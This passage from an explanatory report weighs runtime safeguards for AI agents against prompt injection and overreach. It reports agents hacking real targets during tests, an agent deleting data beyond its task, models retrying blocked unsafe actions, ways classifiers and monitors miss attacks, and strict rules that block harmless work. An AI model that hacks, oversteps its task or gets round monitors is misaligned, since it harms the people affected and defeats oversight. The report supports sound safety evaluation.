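Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. On ASB, using the model Llama3.3-70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% when it stopped checking the arguments of calls. Checking arguments allows a rule to limit the shop's agent to paying Northgate instead of letting it pay anyone. When they removed the review of calls missing from the original list, security barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. A list written before the agent starts evidently leaves out many steps that the task needs.

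SARA, which checks each call against the user's goal as the task proceeds, also stopped almost every attack in its main tests, but it interfered more with ordinary work. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports tests on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks depend more on what the agent finds while working. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, SARA reduced the attack success rate from 15.79% to 0.06%, or from about 557 of 3,528 attacks to two. The highest attack success rate with SARA in the four main comparisons was 0.63%.

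With no attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of the AgentDojo tasks with SARA, down from 72.5% without it. The largest drop in the main comparisons was on AgentDyn with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from 79.0% to 67.1%, so the agent would finish about 85 tasks for every 100 it finished without SARA. Most companies' agents are not under attack most of the time, so this drop would affect them far more often than the protection would help them.

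Stricter designs can reduce task completion much more. In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL, an earlier system that keeps a model's planning separate from the untrusted text it reads, also stopped every AgentDojo attack. But Qwen3-max completed 43.1% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3%.

Both teams used models older or smaller than those companies now choose for demanding work. Newer models resist many of these attacks by themselves, so enforcement would probably prevent fewer successful attacks on them. The teams also used fixed sets of attacks, whereas a real attacker can reword an attack after each refusal. Rewording should be less effective against ToolFence's fixed checks than against the models that both systems use to interpret requests or review calls.

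### Why a strict rule stops harmless work

Suppose the shop's owner has approved the payment to Northgate, and a colleague corrects Northgate's phone number before the agent sends the money. A rule that blocks payment after any change to the supplier's record would stop this payment, while a rule that checks only the account number, the amount and the approval would allow it. Both rules would stop the payment if someone had changed the account number.

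*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this difference matters. The study used sixteen operations an agent might carry out on a company's systems, such as deleting an unused file or granting an employee a role. Just before each operation took effect, a second program could change something in the database. Some changes made the operation unsafe, and others did not affect it.

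| The rule blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Trials that ended with the work safely done |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record that the agent read has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A condition that the action depends on no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

All three rules prevented every unsafe action that their designers had planned for. With no rule, 45.5% of the actions were unsafe.

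The needless blocks explain almost all of the difference in completed work. Harmless changes occurred in 1,600 of the 3,520 trials for each rule. The rule about changed records blocked 80% of those, or 1,280 trials, which is 36% of the total. Subtracting 36 points from the condition-based rule's 74.4% gives roughly the 38.1% that Zheng and colleagues observed for the stricter rule. Against the dangers in this part of the test, the stricter rule was no safer and completed about half as much work.

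The rule about changed records would needlessly block more attempts at a company whose records often change for trivial reasons. In a busier test, with sixteen programs writing to the database at once, Zheng and colleagues raised the share of harmless changes from 10% to 70%, and the rule's needless blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts.

The stricter rule, which blocks an action if anything in the record has changed, did help against dangers that nobody had listed. Zheng and colleagues added five, including a file that another program starts to use just before the agent deletes it. The stricter rule stopped three of the five unsafe actions, while the condition-based rule allowed them all because its conditions didn't cover them. A company that is unsure whether it has listed every danger may therefore want a stricter rule for deletions than for routine updates.

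Enforcement also depends on the source of the data a rule checks. For example, a rule can compare a record's current version number with its version number when the agent read it. When the rule took the earlier number from the model's request, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of replayed decisions, because models sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the current one. No unsafe changes got through when the surrounding software recorded the earlier number itself.

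The message an agent receives after a block affects whether it tries again. The models retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time when the system reported only that the version had changed and showed a possibly outdated copy of the record. That fell to 1.6% when the system named the failed condition and gave the current value. The rule would have blocked the retries anyway, but a clear explanation reduces the time agents waste on them. These models were fairly small and ran on the researchers' own machines, and larger ones may need less explanation.

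### The developers' checks on their own incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have run their current safeguards on records of attacks their models carried out during testing. The results are encouraging, but the companies were assessing their own safeguards on cases they already knew about.

Based on preliminary experiments, OpenAI says that auto-review, the second model that reviews certain tool calls in Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. The missed actions may have been minor, or they may have been enough for the attack to continue. OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the tests, but monitoring has failed both because it misclassified what agents were doing and because people didn't act on alerts.

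Anthropic found that its cyber classifiers, which detect hacking, would have almost immediately blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. This is weak evidence that they would catch an agent that starts hacking during an ordinary task, so Anthropic also ran them on the models' actions alone. A single flag is enough to end a session, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, including many before the model reached the internet.

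Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in its hacking tests because they flag so much. Using them would have prevented the incidents, but only by blocking the tests altogether. The classifiers are more useful in ordinary products, where few customers need an agent that attacks networks.

Anthropic got more mixed results from auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a classifier checks proposed actions instead of the user. If the classifier denies an action, the agent sees the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user. These are the shares of actions that Anthropic says auto mode would have denied:

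| Model in the incident | Actions denied | What the model did after a block, in a limited number of replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried something similar, and met another block |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic concludes auto mode would have stopped the first two attacks but might not have prevented harm in the third. It suspects the third looked too much like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, and the classifier had been told not to block the intended activities of such an exercise.

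Anthropic says the real-time classifier it has since built for its tests reliably catches the behaviour in all these incidents. This shows the gap is closed for attacks like these, but is weaker evidence about attacks that unfold differently. A safeguard that flags nearly everything would also have a high detection rate, so a customer would need to know how often this one interrupts legitimate work.

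### Harm within the permissions

An enforcement point stops only actions that break its rules, so an agent can still do harm while following them. ToolFence did worst on AgentLAB, where 20.1% to 38.3% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. Attackers in those tests planted false options in the records an agent consulted, so that a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job. The reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions in response.

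Narrower permissions fix part of this problem. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues tested permissions on 285 unauthorised and 227 legitimate proposals. Permissions that named only the tool let through 89% of the unauthorised proposals. The share fell to 1.75% when each permission also specified where the values had to come from, the stage of the task and the number of uses allowed. Every version allowed all the legitimate proposals.

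The 1.75% consisted of five proposals from a single task, in which the user's request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence treats the user's request as authorization, so it had no basis for blocking them. Preventing this kind of fraud requires a step beyond checking the agent, such as phoning the landlord to confirm the new account. A company can limit the damage from other permitted mistakes with safeguards like Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, which works even if no one foresaw the reason for the deletion.

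### People who stop reading the requests

When rules can't determine whether an action is safe, the system can ask a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests probably concern safe commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

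According to Anthropic's results, as reported by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands in a test, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and its rate didn't fall over time.

These results support asking users for approval less often, as Surapani and colleagues recommend, more than they support removing human approval altogether. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. Unlike the fiftieth request to run a command, a plan describes the whole job and arrives once, when the user is thinking about the task. The shop's owner would probably read a request to pay a new account if it were the only request that week.

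### Reviewing models that make mistakes

A model that replaces a tired person still makes errors, but of a different kind. Anthropic's earlier test results for auto mode, reposted by gu-log (2026), show that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, which is the failure behind the PocketOS deletion. Because that sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

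An independent test found far more errors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an early version of auto mode on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were not, such as a request to clean up old files without saying exactly which ones. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises the results for 253 actions, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that should have been blocked and blocked 19.8% of those that should have gone ahead.

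Some of these misses occurred because the version tested did not send every type of action to the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the overreaches it did review. The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, so the results don't imply that four out of five overreaches would get through in ordinary use. But these cases resemble accidents that companies have reported, since the PocketOS agent also guessed at the limits of its task. Another model, Claude Opus, labeled which actions were wrong, with some human checking, so some labels may be wrong.

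A reviewing model can stop a long attack without catching every bad action, but its misses aren't independent. If they were, a model that missed 17% of bad actions would let through an attack that needed five of them about once in 7,000 attempts. Auto mode would have allowed 93% of the internal research model's actions because it misread the situation from the beginning. Many accidents, such as the deletion at PocketOS, also require only one bad action. Fixed rules are therefore better for the few irreversible actions that a company can name in advance, and the reviewing model can cover the rest.

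### Attacks on the enforcement system

A capable enough agent, or an attacker using one, could try to break into the enforcement point instead of obeying it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, although the model's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

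An enforcement point can be much smaller than a company network, so it should be easier to defend. The agent needs to reach it only to submit tool calls, and an administrator can keep the enforcement point's settings and credentials on a separate machine. The enforcement point could still have an unknown flaw, like those OpenAI's agents found in the package service.

OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the controls. It recommends several overlapping, independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them at once. For the shop, the enforcement point could check the supplier's account while the bank separately limits the daily total. An agent that took over the enforcement point would still face the bank's limit. But that limit would add very little if both controls relied on the same administrator password.

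### Delay, engineering and lost autonomy

The delay is the best-measured cost. Most of it comes from calling additional models, while a fixed rule takes almost no time.

| Kind of check | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule applied to a database write | The write typically takes 0.10 to 0.19 milliseconds, no longer than it takes without a rule |
| ToolFence, which uses fixed rules and occasional model review | An average task takes 10.3 seconds instead of 6.3 |
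| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text | An average task takes 81.7 seconds instead of 6.3 |
| SARA, which uses models for most of its judgments | The models read 1.9 to 2.2 times as much text per task |

The database times come from Zheng and colleagues. The task times come from Li and colleagues, who had an interest in showing that ToolFence is faster than its rivals. SARA's figure measures computing cost, which affects the bill more directly than it affects waiting time. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* attributes part of that cost to agents replanning after a refusal.

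Having a model review every call is not necessarily safer. When Li and colleagues tried this on ASB with Llama3.3-70B, tasks took 3.6 times as long as with no defence, and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. With the full ToolFence system, tasks took 1.8 times as long, and 5.1% of attacks succeeded.

Most claims about the engineering effort runtime enforcement requires lack measurements. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. That is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report the hours involved, and it was explaining why it built an alternative.

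Before ToolFence can run, someone has to review every tool and decide which of its arguments are sensitive. Zheng and colleagues had to write conditions for all sixteen operations. Leaving out the condition about current authorisation let unsafe actions through in 8.0% of replayed decisions.

To protect files that other programs still use, they first tried the obvious repair, which was to check for other users before deleting a file. That check failed in all 100 trials in which another program began using the file during the deletion. A better repair made the two programs take turns, and it prevented every unsafe deletion. It added only about 0.2 milliseconds to each deletion, so the main expense was having an engineer who understood why the first repair didn't work.

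Runtime enforcement can reduce an agent's autonomy in two ways. An agent may fail to finish a task because a rule blocks a step it needs. Benchmarks measure this directly, and the loss ranged from about one percentage point with ToolFence to about 12 in SARA's main comparisons. An agent may also have to wait for a person. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode than under the previous default.

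Anthropic also reports that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not have caused the increase, since teams that adopt a new feature early may already have been relying more on agents. More changes don't necessarily mean more useful work, either. The longer stretches without interruption also give people fewer chances to notice that an agent has misunderstood the task.
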